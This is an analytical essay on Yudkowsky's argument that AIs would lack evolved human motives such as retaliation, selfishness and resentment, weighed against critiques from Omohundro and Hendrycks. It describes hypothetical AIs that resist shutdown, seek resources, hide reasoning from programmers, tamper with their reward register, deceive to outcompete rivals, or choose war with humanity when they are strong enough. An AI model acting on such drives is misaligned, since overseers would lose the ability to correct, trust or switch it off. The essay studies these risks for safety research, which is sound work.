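A more persistent objection was that instinct is faster than reasoning, so an AI that can rewrite its own program and sometimes finds retaliation useful might give itself a reflex to retaliate. It would then have deliberately acquired the human motive.

Yudkowsky agreed that a seed AI could strike back by instinct. To show why it would not want to, he first explained why humans hit back by reflex, which is mainly because a reflex was easier to evolve than reasoned retaliation. Animals were hitting back long before any of them could reason about deterrence, so the reasoned version could not have come first. Nor has anyone found genes that store abstract knowledge. Even if genes could store it, "punching back is good" would have evolved before "punching back is good because it makes others less likely to punch you", because it is simpler.

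The other reason is that human brains are slow in one particular respect. Yudkowsky takes a brain to have about a hundred trillion synapses (the connections between nerve cells), each working at about 200 steps per second. He compares it with an imaginary AI running on 32 processors at 2 gigahertz, or two billion steps per second each. Simple multiplication gives the last two rows of this table:

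| | Human brain | Imagined AI |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per second, each unit | 200 | 2 billion |
| Units working at once | 100 trillion | 32 |
| Total steps per second | 20,000 trillion | 64 billion |
| Consecutive steps in a fifth of a second | 40 | 400 million |

The brain does about 300,000 times as much computation in total as the AI, but nearly all of it in parallel. A man with a fifth of a second to respond to a punch has time for only about 40 steps in a row, too few to think through the case for deterrence, so his brain needs to have the answer ready. The AI can go through a long chain of reasoning almost instantly, though it would struggle to imitate the brain's parallel processing.

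Yudkowsky distinguished between inventing an argument and repeating it. The first time someone punches the AI, it may need long conversations with its programmers to understand what has happened. The second time, it only has to repeat reasoning it has already checked, which he thought might take between a hundredth and a tenth of a second. Most of the work in responding would be controlling an arm or thinking of something effective to say.

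Yudkowsky estimated that a built-in reflex to strike back would make the whole response between 0.01 percent and 1 percent faster. But the AI would lose the ability to judge each case by its supergoals, and would sometimes hit people when its current goals opposed doing so. It would use those same current goals to decide whether to install the reflex.

An example with invented numbers shows how unattractive this reflex is. Suppose a good response to an attack is worth 100 to the AI, a response 1 percent faster is worth 101, and in one case out of fifty the AI ought not to hit back and would lose 100 by doing so. Over fifty attacks, the reflex gains 49 and loses 100. To break even, the AI would have to be right to hit back about 99 times out of 100, or about 9,999 times out of 10,000 if the reflex were only 0.01 percent faster.

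Yudkowsky's percentages are guesses about a machine that nobody had built, and he noted an exception. An extra step takes almost no computation if the AI performs it once, but it can take a lot inside a loop that repeats millions of times, so an AI might have good reason to make some of its internal habits automatic. Retaliation is a poor candidate because it happens rarely and a mistake does serious harm.

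The reply doesn't rest only on speed, so it would still hold if the figures contained quite large errors. An AI that uses its current supergoals to decide whether to install a reflex will install it only if it expects the reflex to serve them. If the AI cares about people and judges correctly, it will not install a reflex that causes a catastrophe, however fast the reflex is. The argument does not cover an AI that has bad supergoals or one that misjudges how often the reflex will misfire.

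### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Yudkowsky's early writing on this subject uses three ideas from evolutionary psychology, often within a few paragraphs of each other:

- Complex design needs a cause. Something has to build an intricate mechanism, whether natural selection or an engineer.
- A complex adaptation is universal within a sexually reproducing species, apart from differences between the sexes and individual defects.
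- People misjudge unfamiliar minds because every mind they have ever met had the same basic machinery as their own.

The fact that all humans feel anger doesn't imply that AIs will lack it, and Yudkowsky's conclusion about AI doesn't depend on that inference. But a reader could easily draw it from, for example, *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, which starts with the genetics, goes on to the emotions that all known cultures share, and then criticises Hollywood's portrayal of AI.

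The conclusion that an AI would not retaliate by instinct depends on the claim that complex design needs a cause and the premise that nothing in the AI's construction supplies one. It does not depend on whether all humans share the instinct. If only half of humanity had it, it would still be an intricate mechanism with a long history of selection behind it, and a program written from scratch would still lack it. Even if all humans had it, an AI might well become angry when someone hit it if complex mechanisms tended to form by themselves in anything intelligent.

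Supergenes, and personality types that do better when they are rare, are problems for the claim that all people share the same design. They could show that humans are more varied than Yudkowsky thought, but that would not make a computer any more likely to want revenge. A critic of his conclusion about AI has to identify something that would give a computer that motive.

The universality of human psychology matters more to the claim that people misjudge AIs. Humans share one mental design, so they have had little practice at asking what kind of mind they are dealing with. They would have had to learn to ask if there were several designs. This may explain why people resist Yudkowsky's conclusion, but it doesn't prove them wrong, because someone with an evolved tendency to expect anger in a machine may also have a good argument for expecting it.

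### Why people expect machines to have feelings

People rarely notice what is always there. *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* points out that nobody who meets an intelligent being asks whether it can feel joy, just as nobody checks a room for oxygen before going in. Yudkowsky thought people's philosophies made this worse. Someone who believes romantic love is the meaning of life will quickly find reasons why every AI must fall in love. He wrote that almost everyone agrees in general that an AI would be alien, but is still shocked by each specific example.

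Yudkowsky (2006) explains the mistake using thunder gods. The Norse supposed that a powerful being threw lightning when it was angry. This explanation is far more complex than Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism and take years of study to understand, because a being that gets angry needs something like a brain. It sounds simpler only because listeners have the machinery for anger in their own heads and can use it without knowing how it works. Similarly, someone who says "the AI resented being switched off" assumes a large and intricate mechanism without explaining where it came from, even though the guess sounds modest.

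The account is plausible, but Yudkowsky supports it with examples, not experiments. His favourite examples come from films. The villains of *The Matrix* (1999) include "agents", programs that look like men in suits and police a simulated world. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he cites them and Skynet, the computer that tries to wipe out humanity in *Terminator 2*, as clear cases of AIs that are not Friendly. He liked both films but thought they got AI wrong.

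He later focused on Agent Smith, who begins as a cool, unemotional interrogator. Under enough stress, Smith loses his composure, talks about how much humanity disgusts him, and makes the facial expression that humans everywhere use for disgust. For a real AI to do this, someone would have had to build a capacity for disgust, connect it to the muscles of a simulated face, and add a way of suppressing it that failed under pressure. The film offers no reason for anyone to have done so. It treats human emotion as the natural condition of any mind, visible as soon as self-control fails.

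*Creating Friendly AI* includes a list of similar clichés. Screen AIs behave like emotionally repressed humans, and one that has shown no reaction to thousands of deaths will feel remorse on killing its creator. They are puzzled by tears and laughter and ask people to explain them, yet they never need anyone to explain the wish to win an argument, because they already have it. This last example is the most revealing. Crying has obvious physical signs, so a screenwriter remembers that a machine might not do it. Wanting to bring others round to your own opinion is just as human but much less conspicuous, and the screenwriter gives it to the machine without noticing. (Films are only indirect evidence of what people believe, since a screenwriter also needs characters that an audience can follow.)

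Yudkowsky still thought AI could be dangerous, but he believed Hollywood had taught people to worry about the wrong things. He made a related point about stories in which a wish or an order goes wrong. In some, a resentful spirit deliberately twists the words. In others, a golem, a creature made of clay, follows its instructions without understanding them. One of his examples, from Terry Pratchett's novel *Feet of Clay*, is a golem that polishes the dishes until they are as thin as paper. People who expect the resentful spirit will look for signs of hostility, which a machine that behaves like the golem will not show.

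### Evolved and designed minds

Yudkowsky restated the contrast between humans and AIs in "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", a book chapter written in 2002 and published in 2007. The chapter is mainly about how to build an intelligent machine rather than retaliation, but it gives a fuller account of why evolution leaves an animal with separate urges where a designer could use a single set of goals.

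Most of the human goal system evolved before human ancestors could reason about their goals, so behaviour that helped them survive and reproduce tended to become an independent drive. Yudkowsky gives the example of the sex drive, which people feel whether or not they want children, and so they use contraception. He adds that primates living in complex groups evolved other such drives, including aggression towards those who offend against the community. This aggression resembles the urge to hit back, and it fits his description of retaliation as something humans want for its own sake.

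General reasoning evolved last in humans, and evolution has had little time to adapt the older parts of the mind to it. Yudkowsky doubted that they would adapt easily, because selection can rarely make several interdependent changes at once. Programmers can make such changes together, and they can plan for general intelligence from the start. He expected a successful AI to begin as a weak but complete general intelligence and then become more complex, whereas our ancestors were already very complex before they became generally intelligent. An AI that developed in this order would not need older drives to do the work of reasoning.

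He lists freedom from traits left over from evolution among the possible advantages of an artificial mind. If people could edit their own code, he says, they would make themselves enjoy the treadmill and feel less bored when doing their taxes. He also warns against treating humans as typical of intelligent minds, because they are the only generally intelligent species anyone has been able to study, and one example isn't enough to generalize from.

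That warning applies to his own side as well. If humans are the only example, it is hard to know which of their features belong to intelligence in general and which are accidents of their history. The chapter gives two cases where the obvious answer may be wrong. Evidence from brain injuries suggests that people use the brain's equipment for recognising faces to become expert at other fine visual distinctions too, so it might be relevant to building a machine that sees, even though it seems purely human. Early AI researchers also assumed that a machine could think without anything like human senses. Yudkowsky thought this was a reasonable guess, but that their failures were one reason to believe it was mistaken.

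Neither case involves a motive or gives any reason to think that a machine needs anger. But both show that a designer can't simply remove whatever looks human and expect the rest to work. Yudkowsky later decided that he had not avoided the problem himself. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he recalls that in 2002 he believed he opposed human-like AI designs, even though he was still looking to the human brain for inspiration.

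## Selfishness, self-serving belief and rebellion as evolved traits

Yudkowsky admitted that retaliation itself had little relevance to Friendly AI, but he applied the same reasoning to selfishness, self-serving belief and resentment of whoever is in charge, three human traits that would matter a great deal in a powerful machine. An AI with these traits would oppose its makers. He argued that an AI would have none of them unless someone put them there, and much of his advice to designers follows from that.

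### Goals with a self at the centre

He used "selfishness" to mean any observer-centred goal system, that is, any set of goals that gives special weight to the one who holds them. This includes more than letting twenty strangers die to save one's own skin. Ordinary decent people are selfish in this sense too, since they worry more about their own health and children than about a stranger's.

Yudkowsky saw no reason why an evolved mind would have goals centred on anything but itself. Selection acts mainly on the individual, and has done since our ancestors were single cells competing in the sea. Animals also look after their offspring and relatives, and people help partners who return the favour. He described this as selection on the individual "spilling over" onto others who affect its reproduction. Everyone's goals therefore have the same form, but the "I" in them refers to a different person.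 Two people with the same psychological machinery can still fight over the same piece of food.

An AI's goals would have no such centre. Yudkowsky imagines someone pointing at a young AI and saying "Look at that!" The AI turns to look behind itself and asks "Where?" He meant this to illustrate the AI's moral outlook. It would see that the people around it matter, but if someone asked about its own welfare, it would say "The welfare of what?" An older AI would understand the question but wouldn't find it any more persuasive.

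The AI would still have a concept of itself, which it would need in order to improve its own program. Many of its subgoals would involve keeping parts of itself in good order. Yudkowsky compared this to his attitude to his computer, which was very useful to him but which he didn't value for its own sake. (Critics later argued that an AI with this attitude would still defend itself, as a subgoal of almost anything else it wanted.)

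He also considered the idea that any mind able to think about itself will come to value itself. He replied that if self-concern came from a goal system's ability to refer to itself, the goal system would value the goal system. People value the whole person, body included, and the whole person is what survives and reproduces. This is good evidence that selection produced human self-concern, but weaker evidence about machines, because some other process could give a machine a special concern for some part of itself.

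### Why suppression would fail

Yudkowsky called the lack of an observer-centred goal system the "foundation stone" of Friendly AI. He thought a mind would lack such a system unless one were added. Unlike a saint who has overcome his selfish impulses, an AI without this system would have none to overcome.

The difference matters because a seed AI can rewrite its own program. If selfishness were inherent in every mind, designers would have to build safeguards to suppress it, and the AI would have a motive to remove them and would get better at doing so as its intelligence improved. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a selfish mind enslaved in this way would be "untenable". Designers would not face this struggle with an AI that had never been selfish.

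He therefore advised builders to leave selfishness out, even if they were certain that selfish AIs would be more efficient. An unselfish AI could always make itself selfish if unselfishness turned out to be a mistake, but making a selfish AI unselfish would be much harder. He also answered correspondents who thought that pleasure, market competition or the exchange of favours would make an AI selfish anyway.

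Even artificial evolution might not produce selfishness. Yudkowsky describes an AI that is copied, randomly mutated and selected for its skill at chess. Its pawns are constantly in danger, but its memory and program are at risk only when it loses games, so it would evolve an instinct to protect its pawns but not its memory. This result depends on selecting only for chess skill. If programs competed directly for memory, those that defended their share would do better, and something like selfishness could evolve.

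### The four candidates for chief

People are also biased in their beliefs. They tend to overrate their own trustworthiness and to find reasons why what they want would be good for everyone. Yudkowsky explains this with a story set twenty thousand years ago, in which four equally able people want to be chief:

| Candidate | Real motive | What the candidate tells the tribe | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
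| First | The perks | That he wants the perks | Yes |
| Second | The good of the tribe | That she would do as well as anyone else | Yes |
| Third | The good of the tribe | That he would do far better than the others | Yes, but he is mistaken |
| Fourth | The perks | That she would do better than the others | No |

Nobody has a reason to support the first candidate, and the second has nothing special to promise. The fourth makes a good promise, but she is lying, and her listeners have evolved to detect lies. The third makes an equally good promise sincerely, so he wins. A mutation that made people overestimate themselves in this way would spread.

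This explanation depends on lie detection, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a boast wins 60 supporters if the tribe believes it, a modest claim wins 30, and a caught liar wins none. If the tribe catches liars 60 percent of the time, the fourth candidate, who lies, averages 24 supporters, fewer than the modest second candidate's 30, while the sincerely overconfident third gets all 60. If the tribe could never catch a liar, the fourth would also get 60, and sincere overconfidence would have no advantage over lying. Selection favours sincere overconfidence only in creatures that try to deceive each other and sometimes fail, which Yudkowsky calls "imperfectly deceptive social organisms".

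The story shows how such a bias could evolve, but Yudkowsky offers no experiment to show that it evolved this way. Overconfidence can also be harmful, since a man who overrates his strength may pick a fight he can't win. And listeners who know that every candidate exaggerates should discount what they hear. That might not remove the bias, though, because they would also discount an accurate candidate's claims, leaving her worse off than the rest.

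For an AI to evolve the same bias, he thought that three conditions would have to recur:

- The AIs would have to be in social situations, where they could compete and cooperate.
- They would have to be in political situations, where they could lie or tell the truth.
- They would need something equivalent to a human face, an outward sign that varies with what its owner really believes and is hard to fake.

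Yudkowsky said that this combination could not happen by accident and that creating it on purpose would be extremely reckless. The third condition may be easier to meet than he supposed. If designers inspected the internal records of many AIs and kept only those that appeared to believe their own claims, the records would reveal insincerity as a person's face can. An AI that sincerely overrated its own trustworthiness would pass this inspection.

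Without such a history, he wrote, an AI was as likely to bias its beliefs in favour of a tadpole in some puddle as in favour of itself. He admitted that this was not strictly true, because a malfunction is more likely to affect something inside the AI than a distant tadpole. For example, an AI might start to value its internal measure of success instead of the success itself. But he thought such a fault would be no more likely to last than one that made the AI value a tadpole.

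Yudkowsky thought that an AI that didn't make excuses to itself wouldn't need a committee of other AIs to correct it. Human groups are often more trustworthy than one person because people see through each other's excuses more easily than their own. Science benefits from many minds for a similar reason, since a scientist who has had one great idea may defend it against all later ones. A committee of AIs might still catch ordinary mistakes if its members didn't all make the same ones.

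### Rebellion without resentment

Fiction has long featured artificial servants that turn on their masters. The encyclopedia article *Friendly artificial intelligence* describes stories in which humanlike creations are intelligent and powerful but held as slaves, and this conflict leads to disaster. Readers find this plausible because a human in the same position would be furious.

Yudkowsky explained the fury as another product of selection. He wrote that for millions of years, tribal politics had been a main factor in who got food and the best mates. People who noticed that others were exploiting them, resented it, and seized a chance to overthrow the chief would have left more descendants. He added that "replace" was a better word than "overthrow", since the rebel usually wanted to be chief himself. He thought an AI would not resent taking orders, because it has no ancestors who benefited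 from resenting their low status.

He still thought that an AI whose Friendliness failed might do things people would regard as hostile, and might even try to exterminate humanity. He guaranteed only that it wouldn't first make a speech about how humans had become obsolete like the dinosaurs. The cause of the disaster would be a mistake in the AI's goals rather than resentment. Better treatment might prevent a slave revolt, because a slave revolts over how his master treats him, but it wouldn't stop an AI from killing people because of mistaken goals.

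When people asked whether an AI would decide to serve its own goals instead of humanity's, Yudkowsky asked where those goals would come from. In his design, the AI would want to be Friendly, rather than follow orders imposed on its real desires, just as he was an altruist because he wanted to be one.

### The adversarial attitude

Designers who expect an AI to rebel will try to restrain it. Yudkowsky called this expectation the adversarial attitude and thought it came from people's instincts for dealing with a possible enemy. Its best-known product is the novelist Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people, require it to obey them, and allow it to protect itself only when doing so conflicts with neither duty.

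Yudkowsky's main objection was that a rule imposed from outside can't last in a mind that rewrites itself. Suppose a programmer adds code that makes a young AI believe the sky is green, whatever its cameras show. The AI will believe this for a while, but once it can examine its own beliefs, it will find the error and correct it. If someone instead deleted a faster method of sorting data, the AI would sooner or later reinvent it, because it serves the AI's goals. Yudkowsky concluded that a feature would survive only if the AI would eventually have produced it on its own.

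A designer who insists on an outside rule then has to protect it. He adds a second rule to stop the AI from removing the first, then more rules to stop it from thinking in ways that might lead it to object. He begins to prefer a stupid AI, because every increase in its intelligence threatens the rules. Yudkowsky called this the "Adversarial Swamp". He wrote, "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," and thought these safeguards would come into use only after the main effort had failed.

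People also worry that an AI will follow an order literally while defeating its purpose. Yudkowsky replied that nobody has this trouble with their own intentions. A woman who decides to cross the street doesn't worry that she might pave it over or spend the rest of her life crossing it. He hoped to give an AI good intentions of its own, which it would understand as easily as people understand theirs.

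### Unity of will

His alternative was "unity of will", in which the AI and its programmers make the same decisions because they want the same things. Humans seldom achieve this because each person's goals centre on a different self. If John Doe tells Sally Smith that his philosophy is "Look out for John Doe", she takes it to mean that she should look out for Sally Smith. But if one of Doe's followers tells her that everyone should worship the great leader John Doe, she takes this literally. If the AI has no special concern for itself, and the programmer stops expecting it to, they can discuss the AI as though it were somebody else.

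They could then agree on safeguards against the AI's own failure. In another invented example, a safeguard makes a Friendly AI 1 percent less useful and an AI that has gone wrong 90 percent less harmful. The AI can do 100 units of good if it stays Friendly and 100 units of harm if it doesn't, and it estimates a 5 percent chance of going wrong. The safeguard reduces the expected good by 0.95 units and the expected harm by 4.5 units, so a Friendly AI should want it. A selfish AI might refuse, because it would count any loss of its own power as a loss.

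Yudkowsky's most detailed example is concealment. A Friendly AI should want its programmers to see what it is thinking, so that they can correct its mistakes. It should also realise that if a future version of itself decides to hide something, that version has probably gone wrong. The programmers might instead be making a serious mistake, in which case hiding from them would be right, but he judged this less likely and less disastrous. So the AI should help to build a safeguard that its future self can't defeat, such as a readable record of its thoughts in storage it can't alter.

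Unity of will meant that the AI should agree with an idealised, altruistic version of the programmers, or better still of humanity, without copying the programmers' faults. Yudkowsky warned programmers that they could invent a plausible justification for almost anything. As a test, he told them to imagine that the only way to get a Friendly AI was to turn themselves into one, and to ask whether they would still make the same decision.

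### Why the argument was reassuring in 2001

Yudkowsky's use of evolutionary psychology here was hopeful, although he later became known mainly for warning that AI could destroy humanity. He introduced his discussion of selfishness by saying that the absence of such instincts was "one of the only reasons why Friendliness is possible at all". If every intelligent being wanted power for itself, anyone who built one far more intelligent than humans would be building a master. His argument removed that assumption, so one could imagine an AI that was both enormously powerful and willing to help.

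The argument also removed a common objection to giving an AI so much power. According to a summary of *Creating Friendly AI* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, the tendency to abuse power evolved in humans and need not exist in other minds. On Yudkowsky's account of human nature, it would be madness to put a human in charge of all the matter in the solar system. But the argument let him seriously consider giving that position to a "Sysop", a superintelligent AI that would manage matter much as an operating system manages a computer, and stop people from harming each other.

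The argument also fitted the plans of his institute, the Singularity Institute, which wanted Friendly AI to arrive before other dangerous technologies, especially machines that could build copies of themselves atom by atom. It had started its own project to create Friendly AI. He said he hoped "to win cleanly, safely", without coming near the limits of the first set of safeguards. He still planned for the possibility that everything would go wrong at once, and wrote that the harm from a failure could be as large as the benefits of success.

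### From a mind without a self to a mind with the right goals

The argument about selfishness implies that designers won't face an AI that opposes them from the start. It doesn't show that they can give the AI the goals they intend. The traffic controller has no self-centred goals and resents nobody, but it runs over pedestrians because its makers gave it the wrong supergoal.

Yudkowsky knew of a real program whose goals had gone wrong. Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described in 1983, invented its own rules of thumb and gave each a score for its worth. One rule soon reached nearly the highest score possible, 999. Lenat's team eventually found that it had done so by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program produced a promising new conjecture. Lenat had trouble preventing such tricks because the rules could change any safeguard he wrote, so he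 eventually put a small part of the code where they couldn't alter it.

The rule did not evolve in a tribe, and it was far too simple to be a complex adaptation. It promoted itself because the program rewarded any rule that got credit, whether or not the rule had earned it. Eurisko is therefore consistent with Yudkowsky's claim that an AI would lack human selfishness, but it shows that crude self-promotion can arise without that selfishness. It also shows that a program can score well on its designer's measure of success while defeating the measure's purpose.

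Yudkowsky thought that Lenat's solution would work only for young AIs, and that a more mature AI would recognise such a trick as bad and avoid it. But it would judge the trick by its own supergoals, so this works only if those supergoals are right. His argument for the stability of goals has the same limitation. He wrote that Gandhi could have chosen to become evil but didn't want to, because people would have been hurt. An AI whose only supergoal was fast traffic would have an equally good reason to keep that goal, since changing it would lead to slower traffic.

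His answer was to have the AI treat its goals as possibly mistaken. It would regard each line of its code as evidence of what a programmer thought was a good idea, and compare this with everything else it knew about what people meant. If a programmer wrote an unconscious prejudice into the AI, the AI would discover and remove it as it matured. An AI with a sound core, the desire to be Friendly, could then correct any number of surface errors. This is an advantage over a fixed list of rules because the designers have much less to get right. They still have to get the core right, since an AI with a faulty core might correct its errors in the wrong direction.

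Evolutionary psychology doesn't explain how to give an AI the ability to judge what is friendly, and it suggests that doing so is hard. Yudkowsky held that people make this judgment using complex mental machinery. By his argument, an AI will lack that machinery, just as it lacks resentment, until its designers build it or have the AI learn it. He defended the idea that people largely agree on what counts as friendly, and wrote that their agreement gave programmers a target, but "whether we can successfully hit the target is another question".

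## The case that human-like motives would appear anyway

Yudkowsky's argument fails if something other than a programmer could give an AI human motives. Some of his correspondents thought that any rational mind must seek pleasure, or that only evolution could produce an AI. Others expected competition to make AIs selfish, or thought an AI would treat people as they treated it. He answered all these objections in 2001. A later argument, by the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro, is harder to answer because it predicts some of the same behaviour without assuming any human motive.

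### Pleasure and pain

According to one objection, everything people do is ultimately a way of getting pleasure or avoiding pain. Any rational mind would have to work the same way, so a superintelligent AI would be completely selfish.

Yudkowsky replied that the simplest function of pain is negative feedback, which makes an animal less likely to repeat whatever led to a bad result. In humans, pain also signals damage and forces them to attend to it. Like the urge to retaliate, pain is automatic because it evolved before animals could reason.

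An AI that can reason could do the work of pleasure and pain deliberately. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI crossing a room gets distracted and slips on a banana peel. It infers that the distraction delayed it, so it lowers the priority of the routine that distracted it and raises the priority of those that had suggested watching the floor. If it has broken a toe, it concludes that putting weight on the toe would make later trips harder, so it walks carefully and arranges a repair. It does all this as a subgoal of getting across rooms, without needing to feel pain. This is a good answer to the claim that a mind needs pleasure and pain to learn.

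A subtler version of the objection is that any system that keeps score will come to care about the score. AI researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats with wires in their pleasure centres pressed a button and ignored food. Yudkowsky made two main replies:

- If a mind inevitably confused success with its measure of success, it should go on to confuse the measure with its beliefs about the measure, and so on without end.
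- An AI chooses between futures by its present goals. If it foresees a future in which its score is enormous and its goals have failed, it will think "Uh oh" and not "Oh boy!"

The first reply is weak, because a mind could make the mistake once and stop there. The second is much better, but it assumes that the AI's present goals are about the world. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture he gave in March 2008, explains the difference with a chess robot that counts its wins in an internal register. With some invented numbers, the robot's choice looks like this:

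| | Real wins | Number in the register |
|---|---|---|
| Play chess | 100 | 100 |
| Tamper with the register | 0 | 1 billion |

A robot acts on its present goal, so it will play if that goal is to win games and tamper if that goal is a high number in the register. Yudkowsky's reply works for the architecture he proposed, in which goals refer to things outside the AI, but it doesn't show that every AI will have that architecture. If a program learns by trial and error from a reward signal, its designers may not know whether it has learned to pursue wins, a high number in the register, or something else that increased at the same time. A machine could therefore still end up with something like an addiction, even though the claim that every mind seeks pleasure is false.

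### If an AI has to evolve

Yudkowsky replied that human instincts would need human selection pressures. He also doubted that anyone who bred AIs would keep using evolution for long. Natural evolution can test only whole organisms, while an AI improving itself could test one component at a time.

Yudkowsky compared the options for an AI with 1,000 units of computing power, where testing a proposed change takes 10. The AI could use 990 units to think of one very good change and then test it. It could also try 10 changes with 90 units of thought behind each, 50 changes with 10 units each, or 100 blind mutations. He expected blind mutation to make sense only for very young AIs, whose thinking was worth little. But this is a guess about efficiency, and he admitted that others disagreed.

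Yudkowsky imagined chess programs that evolve to protect their pawns but not themselves. These programs would not evolve a wish to reproduce either. Even if the first program played chess only because it wanted descendants, its descendants would do just as well by simply wanting to win, so selection would reduce the chain of goals to the wish to win.

This also means that breeding could destroy Friendliness. Selection on chess skill preserves only what helps at chess, so a concern for people that never affected a game would disappear. Yudkowsky thought that enough blind evolution might produce a superintelligence, but he wrote of the result, "I don't know what it would be." He would try blind evolution only as a last resort, if the world already faced destruction.

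He thought breeding would be less dangerous if the first generation were already Friendly and intelligent. Such AIs would try to do well on the tests because better AIs would help people, so selfishness would give them no further advantage. They could also check each mutation for damage to their goals. He proposed a first check using a tenth of the available capacity and a second using all of it. If the second check ever caught something the first had missed, everyone should stop. He expected perhaps a thousand such warnings for every harmful mutation that got past both checks, but that estimate would fail if some mutations were hard for both checks to detect for the same reason.

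Evolution by itself is therefore a poor reason to expect an AI to have human motives, though it is a better reason to expect motives that nobody planned, especially when the AI is tested in a narrower range of situations than it will act in.

### Competition among AIs

People sometimes argued that selfish AIs would do better than selfless ones because capitalist societies had done better than communist ones. They reasoned that resources in a market go to whoever uses them best, whereas Friendly AIs would share everything equally.

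Yudkowsky replied that Friendly AIs wouldn't have to share resources equally. If giving more to the best thinkers helped people, the AIs would do it for that reason, and they could trade with each other if trade worked. Humans need markets because people have separate interests, so any arrangement has to give everyone a reason to take part. He thought that selfishness limits how people can cooperate, and that markets are the best way to work within that limit.

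Suppose one plan gives each of two AIs 10 units of something useful, and another gives the first AI nothing and the second 30. If the AIs share the same goal, they will choose the second plan because it produces 30 units instead of 20. If they are selfish, the first will refuse that plan unless it can rely on the second to compensate it. AIs with shared goals can use every arrangement available to selfish AIs, as well as others.

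He also warned against making an AI selfish on purpose. Human selfishness has limits, because other instincts restrain it and a person who threatened the whole group often did badly even in the ancestral environment. An AI whose only supergoal was its own value would have none of these restraints, and he wrote that it would be selfish in the way that "a bacterium is selfish".

His reply shows that a group of unselfish AIs could be at least as productive as a group of selfish ones, but not that unselfish AIs would become the most common kind. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that they would not. His premises are that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfishness. Natural selection requires only a population whose members vary, pass on their traits and differ in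 how well they spread. AIs can meet these conditions without genes, and since people can copy and change software quickly, many generations could pass in minutes.

Hendrycks illustrates this with a story about companies that give AIs goals and limits on how to pursue them. A careful company tells its AI not to break the law, and a less careful one tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has more options and sometimes makes more money, so other companies copy it. People check the AIs' work closely at first, but after months without a problem they stop, because checking is expensive. By the end of the story, the most successful AIs deceive people, seek power and resist anyone who tries to switch them off, although nobody designed them to. A developer who builds an altruistic AI can't prevent this if other developers' AIs outcompete it.

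Hendrycks and Yudkowsky expect different amounts of competition among AIs. Yudkowsky expected the first successful seed AI to get so far ahead that it would have no serious rivals, which would leave no population for selection to act on. Hendrycks describes a similar scenario in which one trustworthy laboratory supplies almost all the world's advanced AI, but he considers it highly improbable. If Hendrycks is right, a company would find it hard to follow Yudkowsky's advice to accept lower efficiency for the sake of unselfishness, because it might lose its customers.

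Hendrycks and Yudkowsky also mean different things by "selfish". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, counts any trait as selfish if it expands AIs' influence at the expense of humans. One of its examples is an AI that helps people build more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder for humans to understand. That AI may have no concern for itself. Much of what Hendrycks predicts could therefore happen without the observer-centred goals that Yudkowsky thought an AI would lack.

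The weakest step in Hendrycks's argument is from competition to selfishness. People choose which AIs to copy, and a customer who catches an AI cheating him will probably replace it. Selection could therefore favour honest AIs where customers can detect cheating, and dishonest ones where they can't. Hendrycks thinks people can resist the pressure towards selfishness, and his proposals include designing AIs' motives carefully, constraining their actions, and building institutions that reward cooperation. His argument is a good reason to doubt that AIs would stay unselfish in a competitive market, even if the first ones were.

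### Kindness in return for kindness

People tend to be loyal to those who treat them well, and some correspondents concluded that humans should earn an AI's friendship. Yudkowsky distinguished between friendship as an alliance that benefits both sides and friendship as loyalty that continues after the benefits stop.

Any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover that alliances are useful, because it gains nothing by offending those who can help or hurt it. He thought this applied to a Friendly AI, an AI whose goal was to build a 200-foot cheesecake, and even an AI that wanted to exterminate humanity. Each would cooperate with people for as long as it needed them.

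He also explained the human instinct for lasting friendship by its advantages to our ancestors. A friend who seems useless now may be needed later, so people who dropped their friends too readily would have lost valuable allies. People also prefer loyal friends and are fairly good at recognising them. An AI would not become loyal merely by seeing that alliances are useful. Someone would have to build loyalty in, or it would have to evolve in social creatures like us.

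The difference matters when the AI is much stronger than people. Suppose peaceful trade is worth 10 to an AI, winning a war against humanity is worth 100, and losing is worth −200. With an even chance of winning, war is worth −50 on average, so the AI prefers peace. With a 99 percent chance, war is worth 97 on average, so the AI prefers to fight. People may have treated it equally well in both cases. Yudkowsky cited Robert Axelrod's work, which found that cooperation remains stable only if the players are roughly equal in power.

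Designers could try to make an AI that would be kind to humanity forever if humanity was kind to it at the start. Yudkowsky saw no reason this would be easier than making one that was kind unconditionally, and thought it added risks. For example, the AI might decide that giving humans 1 percent of the galaxy was enough to return their kindness, and keep the rest.

His reply is convincing for an AI whose goals are already fixed. Treating such an AI well gives it a reason to cooperate while it is weak, but not to stay loyal once it is strong. The reply would be less convincing if kind treatment could change the AI's goals, as many people think a good upbringing changes a child's.

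### Self-preservation without an instinct

Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* introduces the idea that very different goals call for some of the same means. In its example, a visitor to another planet who found a huge structure of metal pipes and high-voltage cables could guess that someone had built it for a purpose, without knowing what the purpose was. An AI might therefore protect itself for the same reason it buys electricity, because both help with whatever it is trying to do.

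Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, gave an early and influential version of the argument. By "drives" he means tendencies that an advanced AI will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. He does not mean instincts. In his lecture he derives them for a robot that wants only to play chess:

1. The robot chooses whatever actions it expects to serve its goal best.
2. If someone turns it off, it will play no more chess.
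3. Letting someone turn it off therefore scores very badly by its goal, so it will try to prevent this.

Similar reasoning leads the robot to want resources. More computing power would improve its play, and *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later restatement of the argument, adds that money would buy chess books and lessons. Almost any goal benefits from more space, time, energy and matter, and an AI with no other concerns has no reason to care whom it hurts to get them. The robot will also protect its goal, because a future version that preferred draughts would play less chess. Omohundro said it would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", and he thought designers could prevent this only by giving the robot better goals.

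In a 2016 post on his website, he reduced the argument for self-protection to one sentence about a chess-playing robot and wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble understanding it. The logic is simple, but it holds only if the robot understands that someone might turn it off, its goal extends into the future, and it loses no more by resisting than it gains.

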